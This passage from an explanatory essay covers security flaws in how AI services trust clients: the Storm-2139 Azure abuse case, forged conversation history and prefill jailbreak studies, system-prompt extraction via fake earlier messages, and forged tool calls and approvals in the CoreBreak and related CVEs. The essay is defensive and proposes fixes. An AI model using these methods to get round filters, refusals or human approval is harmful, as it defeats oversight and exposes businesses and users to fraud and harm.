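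Outsiders cannot tell how many of the thousands of images resulted from each of these causes, because Microsoft sensibly left the prompts and pictures out of its court filings to avoid spreading harmful material. Nor can they check how many prompts would have failed if rewriting had always run. Microsoft's legal claims may also have affected how it described the case. Some of its copyright claims require it to show that the defendants circumvented a technical measure, so it had a reason to present ordinary rewording, altered settings and stolen keys as parts of one circumvention scheme.

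I therefore think the case is good evidence that determined users will build and share their own clients, but much weaker evidence about how often moderation fails because the server trusts those clients.

### The legal claims and the outcome

Microsoft brought seven claims, most of which depend heavily on the stolen credentials. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer intrusion, Microsoft alleges unauthorised access that caused losses well above the law's $5,000 threshold. In its racketeering claim, Microsoft alleges that the group was a continuing enterprise that committed wire fraud and fraud with access devices, and it seeks triple damages. Two claims under Virginia law concern interference with Microsoft's computers and with its customers' contracts, because the group allegedly used up services those customers had paid for.

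The two copyright claims concern the software that runs Azure, not any picture. Microsoft argues that this software, including its content filters, is a copyrighted work, and that the keys and other credentials control access to it. One claim is for getting around those controls and the other is for supplying tools to do so. As an alternative to its actual losses, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 per act for at least 2,500 acts under each claim, or $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim.

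Microsoft based its trademark claim against the people who made the images on the same provenance metadata that helped investigators trace them. The metadata contained Microsoft's registered name, so Microsoft alleges that people could wrongly believe it had sponsored or approved the images.

A case against a paying customer who used the same client would be legally different, because it would involve no stolen key, no drained account and probably no fraud of the kind alleged here. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids working around technical limitations, but the complaint doesn't claim breach of contract, presumably because the defendants had used other people's accounts. The copyright claims include the allegation that the defendants circumvented the content filters, and a ruling on that point would be more relevant to altered clients than a ruling on the theft.

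No such ruling has appeared in the public accounts of the case. Microsoft filed the original complaint on 19 December 2024, according to the legal news service Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The complaint was under seal until January, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. By February 2025, Microsoft was preparing to refer people to criminal authorities in the United States and abroad.

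Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, credits the seizure with cutting off the group's revenue. It reports no judgment, damages or convictions in the Storm-2139 case, though its entry on a phishing case from November 2024 does include prison sentences of two to three years, which an Egyptian court imposed in February 2026. There may have been court action against Storm-2139 that the list omits, but as of Microsoft's 2026 account, the publicly reported result was a disrupted service and untested allegations.

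## Can a user rewrite the conversation the model is given?

A user can rewrite the conversation if the service accepts it from the user's client. The Azure case involved settings and stolen keys, but a user who can edit the conversation record can also change what the model appears to have answered.

### A discount nobody offered

With a stateless API, the client resends the earlier turns with each request. Each turn has a label, such as "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model or "system" for the developer's instructions. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes resending as the default. It adds that developers can write earlier assistant turns themselves. OpenAI also lets developers assemble past turns by hand.

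Suppose an online shop has a chatbot, and its web page stores the conversation and sends it with every new message. A customer asks whether a £40 kettle is on sale, and the model answers that it isn't. The customer edits the stored answer so that it promises 30% off, then asks what the total will be. The model receives both questions with the edited answer between them, and may well reply that the kettle costs £28.

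Nothing in that request distinguishes the edited answer from a real one. The model has no copy of its original answer for comparison, and the client decides which text gets the "assistant" label. The model can judge whether the answer is plausible, but a 30% discount on a kettle is plausible, so it would probably miss the change. The shop's server could catch the false price by checking it against its own price list, which it should do anyway because models sometimes get prices wrong even when nobody has edited the conversation.

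### Microsoft's March 2025 study

In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) tested whether invented conversation history could also get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. They tested 18 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Phi, DeepSeek, Qwen and Yi, on 11 tasks ranging from a rant full of swear words to instructions for making drugs and weapons. They tried each task up to five times, checked the outputs by hand, and counted a task as a success if any attempt produced the restricted content. They found nearly all the models vulnerable, with Meta's older Llama 2 as the notable exception. Most tasks succeeded on the first attempt.

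The models described as "vulnerable" varied widely. Llama 3.1 produced the restricted content for all 11 tasks, but OpenAI's o1 did so for only about half. The paper reports no comparison with plain requests, and many models would probably write some of the milder items, such as a fight scene, if asked directly. The study therefore shows that the models produced restricted content, but not how much the invented history contributed.

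The results are also old, since even the study's newer models, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations behind. Later research has tested altered history in other ways, but the three later studies of model behaviour discussed below did not repeat Microsoft's tasks, so they can't show how current models would perform on those tasks.

### The same text under different labels

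Unlike the Microsoft study, *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 plugins that website owners use to add a chatbot to their pages. Eight of these, used on about 8,000 websites, had the visitor's browser send some or all of the conversation history and did not check whether anyone had changed it. Seven of the eight accepted invented system messages as well as invented answers.

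In a local simulation, the researchers tried to make a water-bottle shop's sales chatbot write computer code, which was outside its job. They put the same kind of instruction under different labels and ran each combination ten times per model.

| The shop's own instructions | Invented system message | Invented assistant answer | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98% | 59% | 10% |
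| Told to stick to its role | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Also told not to write code | 24% | 15% | 0% |

The first column of results covers only five OpenAI models, because the Anthropic and Google models did not accept extra system messages at the time, while the other two columns cover all 11 models. An ordinary user could supply only the text in the last column. The difference between that column and the others therefore comes from letting the client choose the label. Clear instructions from the shop helped but did not remove the difference.

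The effect also appeared on real websites. Kaya and colleagues asked chatbots on 300 sites, all using the most popular plugin, to reveal their hidden instructions. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, but adding an invented earlier message raised that to about 55%. Site owners would have had trouble noticing the forgery, because none of the affected plugins' dashboards showed signs of it. After the researchers reported the problem, the most popular plugin's developers fixed it. The second most popular plugin began logging a warning but remained vulnerable.

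### Can the model spot the change itself?

Models do not accept everything in their conversation history. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in June and July 2026 by replacing a correct earlier answer with a false one and checking whether the model later affirmed the falsehood. GPT-5.4 Mini never did, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite did in 0.1% of later turns, and GLM-4.5-Air did in 2.5%.

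But these falsehoods contradicted facts that the models had learned in training, such as the sum of one and one. A model can't learn from training what a shop offered a customer five minutes ago, so the low figures are probably weak evidence about the kettle example.

Preferences are closer to the kettle case because there is no right answer to look up. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first found which of two options a model consistently chose, for example independent games over blockbusters. They then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that favoured the other option. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions as not its own, depending on the type, and never disowned text it had written. The 9% was for a complete invented answer in an earlier turn, which is what the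 customer in the shop example inserts.

A low detection rate doesn't mean that every alteration works, because models sometimes returned to their usual preference without identifying the insertion. With stronger prompting, Opus 4.5 caught inserted reasoning 95% of the time. However, warning models that someone might have altered their turns also led to more false alarms. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue an altered conversation, and the models almost never mentioned the change.

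A shop could ask the model to check its own history for tampering before each answer, but that seems a poor substitute for recording the model's answers on the server, which avoids relying on the model's guess.

### Services that keep the conversation themselves

Microsoft distinguishes services that accept conversation history from the client from those that keep it on their servers in its blog post about the 2025 study, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*. Microsoft says the second group, including its own Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT, is not susceptible to the attack. A customer of these services can still type "you promised me 30% off", but the model receives this as the customer's claim, not as its own earlier answer.

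Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies. The provider can keep the history on the server, although they warn that storing every user's conversations could be expensive. Alternatively, the client can keep a history that the server has signed, so that the server can detect changes when the client sends it back. Neither remedy works against someone who runs an open model on their own computer, because that person also controls the server.

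Checking a record for changes is much more precise than looking for suspicious wording. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) compared several defences under the same conditions. Its integrity check caught altered stored history in all 126 tests per model and raised no false alarms, while classic defences that look for patterns in the text flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. The perfect score is to be expected, because comparing a record with a reliable fingerprint of the original should reveal any change. The protection fails if the attacker can also replace the fingerprint, so Giovanny and colleagues' earlier paper requires a secret key that the attacker cannot reach.

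A developer can have the provider store the conversation. OpenAI stores each response for 30 days by default and also offers a conversation record that lasts longer. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, but a conversation expires five minutes after its last request. If a customer waited longer than that before asking about the kettle's total, the history would have to come from somewhere else, ideally the shop's own server.

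These features are optional, so a developer who ignores them can still forward whatever the browser sends. They also add an identifier that tells the server which conversation to load, and developers need to protect it. Microsoft advises developers to generate these identifiers on the server and check that the user owns the conversation. Otherwise one user might be able to continue another's conversation.

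### Filters that read only the latest message

Some moderation filters skip the earlier conversation. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, has one that sends users' messages to a moderation service and stops the request if the service flags them. By default, it sends only the latest user message, according to Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail*. A site owner can have it check every user message in the history instead. In both cases it skips the turns attributed to the model, and it never checks the model's output.

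The default of checking only the latest user message is reasonable when the history is genuine, because the filter has already checked each earlier user message when it was the latest. A conversation of *n* user messages therefore takes *n* checks. Checking every user message again on each turn would take *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which for 20 messages is 210 checks instead of 20.

This reasoning fails if the client supplies the history. A user can insert an earlier turn that was never the latest message, so the filter has never checked it. The latest message may be a follow-up that looks harmless on its own but has a different meaning when read after the inserted turn.

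Checking every user message solves only part of this problem. The invented discount is in an assistant turn, which Drupal's filter doesn't read. Even a filter that read every turn would probably allow it, because offering a discount breaks no content rule. Drupal's filter also submits messages one at a time, so it can miss a problem that appears only when two messages are read together, such as the name of a real person followed by a request for more realism. Giovanny and colleagues found the same limit when they compared defences. They split a false premise into pieces that each looked harmless, and none of their checks on individual pieces flagged it.

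A server-side filter should therefore check the conversation as the model will receive it, and a second filter should check the answer. The second is especially useful against the attack in Microsoft's study, because instructions for a weapon are just as recognisable whether the conversation history is real or invented. Microsoft says input and output filters can help protect even models that accept history from the client. These filters would not help with the kettle, because £28 is acceptable output for a chatbot.

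### Developers have good reasons to edit history

The main objection to requiring genuine conversation history is that developers often change it for legitimate reasons. They write sample answers to show a model the format they want. When a conversation gets too long for the model, they replace the early turns with a summary. They also restore saved sessions. Some switch to another company's model partway through, so the new model receives answers it didn't write.

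Providers have encouraged some of this. Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended that developers write the first words of Claude's answer to fix its format or keep a role-play character consistent. Safety researchers also insert text as if the model had written it, for example to test whether the model will continue misbehaviour that it appears to have started. A provider that rejected every assistant turn its model hadn't written would prevent all of these uses.

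But a developer's server can do all of this without letting the customer's browser do it. Microsoft recommends dividing the work this way in its security guidance for AG-UI, a protocol that connects apps to AI agents. The browser or phone app should send only limited input, such as the message text and simple preferences. A trusted server then builds the list of messages and labels the customer's text "user". That server can also add sample answers or a summary, and restore a session from its own storage.

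The plugin study suggests that even cheap products can provide a website chatbot without accepting unchecked conversation history from the browser. Nine of the 17 plugins did this, some by keeping the conversation on a server and others by using the model provider's storage.

An app that keeps conversations only on the user's device, perhaps for privacy, has a better reason to send history from the client. Signing would suit such an app because the server could check the returned history without storing it. The developer's server would also have to sign its own summaries and sample answers, or they would fail the check.

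Separating the browser from the server doesn't restrain someone with a developer account, who is limited only by the provider's own safeguards. The provider could require signed answers from developers too, but it would have to exempt sample answers, and anyone could claim that exemption.

Conversation history can be unsafe even when the user hasn't changed it. Microsoft's guidance on message trust classes assistant messages as untrusted because they come from an external system, the model. A signature on one would show that the model wrote it, but not that the content is true or harmless.

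### What providers have restricted since

Anthropic's models after the Claude 4.5 generation reject a request that ends with the beginning of an answer for Claude to continue, a technique the company recommended in 2025. Anthropic's guide presents the restriction as a compatibility rule and doesn't describe it as a safety measure. Developers can still write complete assistant turns earlier in the conversation, which is all the kettle example needs. Other providers have been slower to restrict even partial answers. For their 2026 study, Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted them through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

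Providers handle a model's reasoning more strictly than its visible answers. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning it returns for the client to send back, and Anthropic requires developers to return reasoning blocks unchanged while the model is using tools. Visible answers have no equivalent protection by default, presumably because developers have many reasons to edit them.

Several recent Claude models have, in one respect, made it more dangerous for a server to forward the browser's messages without checking their labels. When Kaya and colleagues ran their tests, Claude accepted only one system message, at the top of the request, and a plugin that forwarded an extra one usually got an error. The recent models accept system messages partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the one at the top. This lets developers add instructions late, but it also means a server can no longer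 rely on that error to stop a forged instruction.

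## Can a user submit a tool call the model never made?

In several toolkits for building AI agents (models that act through tools), a user could submit a tool call the model never made until the developers fixed the flaws in mid-2026. An invented tool call can make the server act without involving the model, for example by paying a refund, whereas an invented answer, such as the discount on the kettle, only influences what the model writes next.

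### From proposal to action

Suppose the online shop gives its chatbot a refund tool, and a customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken. The model can't move money itself, so it writes a tool call that names the refund tool and gives its arguments, here an order number and an amount. The shop's software checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, such as a number for the amount. It then runs the tool, refuses, or waits for a person to approve. If it runs the tool, it sends the result back to the model, which tells the customer that the money is on its way.

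The AI SDK, a programming toolkit from the hosting company Vercel, lets developers set an approval rule for each tool. In an example from the AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, the server refuses payments by anyone who isn't an administrator, makes small payments immediately and asks for approval above 1,000. An approval takes two requests. During the first, the model proposes the call and the server sends the page an approval request. After the person clicks a button, the page adds the decision to the conversation and sends the updated conversation to the server in the second request. The server then runs the tool.

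In the toolkit's standard setup for chat pages, the server keeps no record between those two requests. It rebuilds the conversation from the client's messages, so it relies on the client for both what the model proposed and what the person decided.

As with other checks in the client, it matters whom the approval protects. An employee's approval of a refund protects the shop, so it shouldn't depend on the customer's browser. A customer's own confirmation, say of a refund to an old bank card, mainly protects the customer. But a customer who forges it can still cost the shop money, because they also choose the arguments and can request £400 where the model would have proposed £40.

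### A call without a model turn

In the software that runs an agent, the next step depends on how the conversation ends. If it ends with a user's message, the software calls the model. If it ends with a tool call that has no result yet, the model has apparently made its decision, so the software may run the tool immediately. This is a sensible way to resume after a pause if the history is genuine. But if the client supplied the history, the server may run a call the model never made, just because it has the right form.

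Training the model to refuse doesn't help, because the model never processes the request. The developer's instructions to the model don't help for the same reason, and neither does a filter that runs only when the model receives a prompt or writes an answer.

Prompt injection differs from a forged tool call because it works through the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested five scenarios in which an attacker manipulates an agent into making harmful web requests. Some of the seven models they tried were much more susceptible than others, so a developer could reduce the risk by choosing a more resistant one, but that would not help against a forged tool call.

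The checks on the tool itself still apply, such as the list of available tools, the required form of the arguments and any permissions. The check on form is weak, because £400 is as valid a number as £40.

### Approvals that the client could invent

Vercel fixed a flaw of this kind in the AI SDK in June 2026. According to the release note in NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202*, the toolkit reconstructed approved tool calls from the client's messages and ran them without rechecking the arguments or checking whether the tool required approval. A client could therefore invent a call and its arguments, present the call as made by the model and approved by a person, and the server would run it.

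After the repair, the server checks the arguments against the tool's required form and rechecks whether the tool needs approval. If the developer has set a secret key, the server also verifies a signature on the approval.

Vercel made the same repair in a pre-release of version 7, where one component had its own copy of the approval code. Vercel switched the component to the shared code because, as NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.0-canary.170* explains, a separate copy could come to differ from the corrected version. MITRE advises managing integrity checks in one central place, which addresses this problem.

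The signature is optional, and without it the repair is incomplete. Vercel's documentation warns that a client can still bypass human review by forging a plausible approval for a call with valid arguments. In the payment example, the server would refuse a forged payment by someone who isn't an administrator, because it checks the user's role again before running the tool. But an administrator could forge the approval for a payment above 1,000, because the rule requires only that someone approve it and the server would accept the forged record as proof.

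### A cleaning step in the wrong order

Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, had a defence to stop an agent from running tool calls its model had never made. When an application accepted conversation history from a web page, the framework removed any unresolved tool call, meaning one with no result. NVD's *CVE-2026-65975 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that this defence failed because the framework chose the position to inspect before it had finished removing messages. If the removals changed which message came last, the framework could run an unresolved call without inspecting it.

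An attacker needed access to an application that used the framework's adapters for web interfaces and had at least one tool that ran without approval. A forged call couldn't automatically run a tool that required approval, so developers who had put every risky tool behind an approval were much less exposed than those who relied on checks around the model's turn, which the forged call skipped.

Versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0 fix the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* (2026), a record in an open-source vulnerability database, rates it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

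OSV's *CVE-2026-54771* (2026) records a more basic flaw in Langroid, another framework for building applications on language models. Before version 0.65.3, an application that offered a chat interface to untrusted users could run tool calls those users supplied, because the software didn't verify who sent them. The flaw scored 8.1.

### CoreBreak

Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a larger group of flaws, which they named CoreBreak, in products from Amazon, Google and Vercel at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. In *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, Wysopal, who sits on the conference's review board, finds one engineering mistake behind all of them: each product accepted some substitute for the model's authorisation without proving that the model had authorised anything. Wysopal stresses that the conditions for an attack differed between products.

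The most direct case of client trust is the flaw in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. Its harness is the managed software that passes messages to the model and runs the tools. If a caller's request ended with a tool call, the harness could run that tool without calling the model, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026). The caller had to be logged in. By 31 July, AWS had fixed the service to reject tool calls that a caller puts in the final message, and customers didn't have to do anything.

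AWS points out that the attacker could reach only the tools configured on the harness. That limit may be loose, because every session includes a tool for running operating-system commands and another for editing files unless the developer restricts them, according to AWS's *Tools*. AWS offers direct command execution as a separate function with its own permission. A caller who was allowed only to talk to the agent might therefore have gained something close to that permission. But each session runs in its own virtual machine with no shared files, according to AWS's *Security and access controls*, which should have kept such commands from reaching other sessions.

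The fix covers only the managed harness. The Python version of Strands, an open-source agent toolkit, behaves similarly. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* explains that this happens because the toolkit treats the history as trusted input, so developers are responsible for keeping untrusted callers from writing to it.

Google's flaw was in how its open-source Agent Development Kit (ADK) handled approvals. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), the framework didn't check that the tool belonged to the agent about to run it, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched those in the original call. Without the last check, an employee in the shop could approve a £4 refund and the server could pay £400. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists all versions before 2.5.0 as affected.

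To exploit it, an attacker had to add or change events in the agent's session history. An ordinary user could do that if the developer let the browser write to the history, but might not have been able to if the developer kept it on a protected server. *CoreBreak*, an analysis on the security blog trackr.live, concludes that before the repair, companies relying on human approval couldn't use an approval record by itself to prove that the call a person had seen was the call that ran.

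Vercel's two flaws had a different cause. They affected packages that connect an application to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode, which work in a sandbox sealed off from the rest of the system. Some powerful tools, such as those that look up passwords or deploy software, stay outside the sandbox, and a relay passes the agent's calls to them. The relay was supposed to serve only an approved helper program, but it recognised that program by a detail that other programs could share. Untrusted code inside the sandbox could therefore use the outside tools without the model deciding to, as NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* explains for Codex. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) reproduces the matching record for OpenCode.

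The untrusted code might come from a malicious software library the agent had installed, so the application's user would more likely be the victim than the attacker. Neither Vercel flaw required the client to send a forged conversation.

| Product | Affected versions | What an attacker needed | CVSS score | Forged data from the client? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SDK approvals | Fixed in 6.0.202; the release note gives no starting version | An application that takes its history from the client | None in the release note | Yes |
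| Pydantic AI | 1.88.0 up to 1.107.1, and 2.0.0b1 up to 2.5.0 (fixed versions excluded) | An application with a web adapter and a tool that needs no approval | 6.5 (version 3.1) | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness | The hosted service before 31 July 2026 | A login with permission to call the harness | 8.6 (version 4.0) | Yes |
| Google ADK for Python | All before 2.5.0 | A way to add or change events in the session history | 9.3 (version 4.0) | Depends on the application |
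| Vercel's Codex package | All before 1.0.29 | Untrusted code in a Linux sandbox, during a session with outside tools | 6.3 (version 4.0) | No |
| Vercel's OpenCode package | All before 1.0.28 or 1.0.29 (the record gives both) | The same as for Codex | 6.3 (version 4.0) | No |

The scores are a poor guide to which application was in most danger. Some use version 3.1 of the scoring system and others version 4.0. On version 3.1, the AWS flaw scores 8.1, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), and the Pydantic AI flaw scores 6.5, even though only the AWS attacker needed a login. The AWS flaw scores higher because its raters assumed a serious loss of confidentiality and integrity, while those rating the Pydantic AI flaw assumed a limited one. The actual loss depends on the connected tools, which the people who rate a framework can't know. A Pydantic AI application that makes payments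 could be in more danger than an AgentCore agent that only looks up the weather.

### Tying the call to a decision

Vercel's fix for the sandbox packages comes closest to a general rule. The relay now accepts a tool call only with a short-lived, single-use authorisation that matches the exact tool name and input in a model event the software itself observed. The equivalent rule for a hosted service is that a tool runs only if the server can match the exact call to a recorded decision by the model and current permissions allow it. Any approval the tool needs must be for that same call.

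The server could record that the model proposed the £40 refund, which order and customer's conversation it belongs to, and that it hasn't been paid yet. When the approval comes back, the server looks up the call in its own record and ignores any copy from the client. It then applies the shop's current rules and marks the call as used.

| What happens | Match with the model's recorded call | Current permissions |
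|---|---|---|
| A customer invents a refund | Stops it, because there is no record | May allow it |
| A customer changes £40 to £400 | Stops it, because the amounts differ | May allow it |
| A customer replays a paid refund | Stops it, because the call is used | May allow it, unless the shop checks earlier refunds |
| Someone persuades the model to refund a stranger's order | Allows it, because the model did make the call | Stops it |
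| An employee loses the authority to pay refunds before the call runs | Allows it | Stops it |

A server needs to check both that the model made a call and that the call is allowed. Spring's *DefaultToolCallingManager Global Resolver Fallback Allows Unadvertised Tool Dispatch via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that the first check wouldn't have caught. Spring AI, a Java framework, gave the model a list of the tools available for each request but didn't fully enforce the list when a call arrived, so hostile text could lead the model to call a tool that wasn't on it. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends a fixed check outside the model before every tool runs, however the agent arrived at the call.

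AWS applies much of the rule to tools that run in the caller's own software. The harness stores the model's original call in the session and waits for the result. If the caller sends another copy of the call, the harness ignores it and continues from the stored one. A duplicate, outdated or replayed result can't resume the work.

But a result that matches a genuine tool call may still be false. One of AWS's examples is a tool that asks a person to approve a purchase and returns the answer. This is reasonable if the developer's server collects the answer from an employee. If the server lets the customer's browser supply it, the customer can approve the purchase, and the harness will still match that approval to a genuine call. Similarly, removing forged tool calls from a history the client supplies doesn't remove forged tool results, and the model may treat them as real.

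One could object that a well-built tool should be safe no matter who proposed the call. Ordinary shopping sites have refund buttons that involve no model, and they are safe if the server checks the order, the amount and the customer's rights. If the refund tool makes the same checks itself, a forged call can do little more than pressing such a button would.

I think this objection is right for many tools, and it is a good reason to put strict checks in the tool before adding elaborate protections around the model. But it fails in two situations. The first is when the tool runs with the agent's permissions instead of the customer's, so it can do things the customer couldn't do directly. AWS lists this as a common mistake. Its own harness doesn't pass individual users' identities to tools when callers log in with ordinary AWS credentials, so developers who need that have to use another login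 method. The second is when the model's judgement is part of the control. The shop may want to give a refund only if the model finds the complaint believable, and the refund tool has no simple rule for checking that. A forged call skips the model's judgement, so the server needs proof that the model made the call.

### An image tool behind a chat filter

Image generation illustrates the second situation because the model may refuse or rewrite a request. Suppose the developer of the greeting-card app builds an image tool that runs on the app's own server. One filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and another checks the model's reply. The tool sends any description it receives to an image model. This design is hypothetical, not a reported flaw in a named service. It also differs from OpenAI's built-in image tool, which OpenAI runs and monitors itself.

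If the server accepts a tool call in the client's history, a user can submit one the model never made. The image description in that call goes straight to the image tool, so the chat filter never reads it and the model can't refuse or rewrite it. This flaw doesn't show in the normal app, where every request passes through the chat turn. There, the filter sees everything the user types and the model can refuse, and the user can't remove either check because both run on the server.

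A check on the server can be as easy to skip as one in the browser if the client can choose where its data enters the process. The only remaining check on the description in a forged call is then the image model provider's filter, if the provider has one.

The developer could attach a filter to the tool that checks the final description and the finished picture, however the call arrived. This would also help with genuine calls, because the model may rewrite the description after the first filter has run. The server would still need to check that the model made the call, because a forged call can pair a harmless-looking description with a false conversation history. If the server has a record of the call, it can match the description to the conversation it came from.

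### How much harm did these flaws do?

There is no public evidence that anyone used the CoreBreak flaws in a real attack. According to trackr.live, researchers reported all four through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately and allowing time for a repair. Vercel published its repaired packages on 10 July and Google on 16 July, so all the repairs were available before the talk. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) shows that the AWS flaw isn't in the KEV catalogue, a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

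That is only modest reassurance, because a forged call can look like ordinary tool use in a company's logs. trackr.live recommends searching for tools that ran without a model call earlier in the same turn. It also warns that incomplete logs can produce false alarms, and that a search which fails to recognise the tool's entries will find nothing even if calls were forged. A company that logged the refund but not the model's decision before it probably couldn't tell whether the model had proposed it.

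The number of published flaws is a poor measure of the problem. Each flaw concerns a framework, and many applications built on it may have had no dangerous tools or may never have accepted history from a client. An application can also be exposed without any published flaw. Wysopal gives the example of Strands, whose behaviour is documented and has no repaired version, so a scanner that looks for known faulty versions won't warn a developer whose server passes a browser's messages straight to the agent.

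## What can a server verify about a request?

A server can check which credentials came with a request, whether a genuine copy of an app was involved, whether the server itself issued the data in the request, and whether the request is new. Each check needs its own mechanism, and passing one is weak evidence that a request would pass the others. For example, a logged-in customer using the genuine app can still send back an altered refund approval.

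| Question | Usual mechanism | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | API key or login token | The sender holds a valid credential | How they got it, and which program they used |
| Which app sent it? | Attestation | A genuine copy of the app was probably involved | Whether a person or a script operates the app, and what they ask for |
| Did the server issue this data? | Message authentication code (MAC) | A holder of the secret key produced exactly this data | Whether the data is true, current or already used |
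| Is it fresh? | Expiry time and a record of what the server has accepted | The server hasn't acted on it before | Whether the action is still allowed |

### Who sent it?

A provider that receives a valid API key knows only that the sender has a copy of it, which is why the stolen Azure keys worked. *Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the keys that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic issue as long-lived, meaning that they stay valid until someone revokes them. A developer who puts a key in a phone app gives a copy to everyone who installs the app.

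The safer arrangement is to keep the provider's key on the developer's server. After the user logs in, that server gives the app a token, often a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a small signed statement of who the user is, what they may do and when the token expires. The app sends the token with each request. The server checks the token, then uses the key to contact the provider.

In the greeting-card app, such a token might last 15 minutes and permit only requests for cards. A thief who copied it could make a few cards on one person's account, but couldn't run any model they liked at the developer's expense. The narrow permissions also restrict the account holder, but the short lifetime does little to limit someone who gets a new token at every login.

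### AI credentials in phone apps

Gao and colleagues collected free AI apps from the US App Store in October 2025 and tested 444 of them. In 282 (64%), they could get an answer from the model by resending the app's request with their own harmless message.

Of the 282 apps, 54 sent a provider's API key from the phone, and about half of those sent the developer's hidden instructions in the same request. Another 92 contacted a server that required no credential. Their developers had moved the key off the phone, as providers recommend, but anyone could use the server that held it. The other 136 sent a token to the developer's server, which accepted the token again when it was replayed.

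The 64% is hard to interpret because it includes those 136 apps. A phone is supposed to hold its user's token, and someone who can chat in the app can usually send the same token from another program. The harm depends on what the server allows, such as sending unlimited messages or choosing any model. The 146 apps with an exposed provider key or an open server, a third of those tested, give a better estimate of how common serious mistakes are.

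The researchers told the developers and tried again 90 days later, when 66 of the apps were still exploitable. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 72% of the 282, but that also counts apps whose servers had gone offline or returned errors. The 66 included 31 apps whose servers still required no credential and 30 whose old tokens still worked. Thirteen of those 30 used tokens with no expiry, and one app's token was valid for 100 years. Another app issued tokens for one hour, but its server did not enforce the limit and accepted one 128 days after it had expired.

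Gao and colleagues found defences against reading traffic in 143 of the apps and got past them in 58. These defences may slow a casual attacker, but they run on the user's device, so they have the same weakness as any other check in the client.

TechRadar reports that one large scan of Android apps found relatively few leaked keys for OpenAI, Gemini and Claude. This result doesn't contradict the iOS study, because a scan for keys would miss an open server, and only 54 of Gao's 282 apps exposed a provider's key directly.

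A scan can also miss keys that later give access to more services. For years, Google told Android developers that they could put keys for services such as Google Maps in their apps, because the keys only identified a project for billing. Quokka's *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access* explains that this changed when Gemini became available in the same Google Cloud projects. Once a developer enabled Gemini, a key in an app that had already shipped could give access to a paid AI model. The security firm CloudSEK found 32 Google keys in 22 popular Android apps with more than 500 million users combined, according to ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026). Quokka counted over 35,000 similar keys in about 250,000 apps, though presumably many of them belong to projects that never enabled Gemini. Restricting each key to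 the service it was made for would have prevented the problem.

Removing a key from the next version of an app isn't enough, because old copies still contain it. According to a University of Vienna summary of a study of 10,331 Android and iOS apps, developers often removed a secret from later versions but forgot to revoke it.

### Which app sent it?

Attestation is evidence from a device or operating system that a request comes from a genuine copy of an app. Apple has offered it to developers as App Attest since 2020. The app has the phone create a cryptographic key pair in protected hardware, which never releases the private key. The developer's server sends a random challenge, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of that developer's app on a real Apple device. The server verifies Apple's certificate and stores the public key. The app can then sign its requests with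 the private key, and a counter that rises with each signature lets the server detect replayed requests.

On Android, the app gets a verdict from Google's Play Integrity service. The verdict covers whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributes, whether the device passes Google's checks, and whether the user's account got the app from Google Play. The app can tie the verdict to a fingerprint of one request, so that nobody can reuse it for a different request. The developer's server reads the verdict, and the developer decides how the server responds.

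Google's Firebase App Check lets developers use App Attest or Play Integrity on phones and reCAPTCHA on web pages without handling each system separately. After a client passes the check, App Check gives it a short-lived token to send with its requests. An ordinary token shows that the client passed, but it isn't tied to the content of any request, so another program that obtains the token can use it with a different request until it expires. Firebase also offers tokens that a server can accept only once.

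Verification is weakest for requests from web pages. reCAPTCHA estimates whether traffic is automated, but a person can alter the page in an ordinary browser and still look human. Attestation is also of little use to a service like Azure OpenAI, whose customers are expected to write their own programs.

Even on a phone, attestation shows only that the app is genuine. A script can still press the app's buttons, and a user can still type a prohibited request into it. If someone has compromised the operating system, the attestation may be unreliable too.

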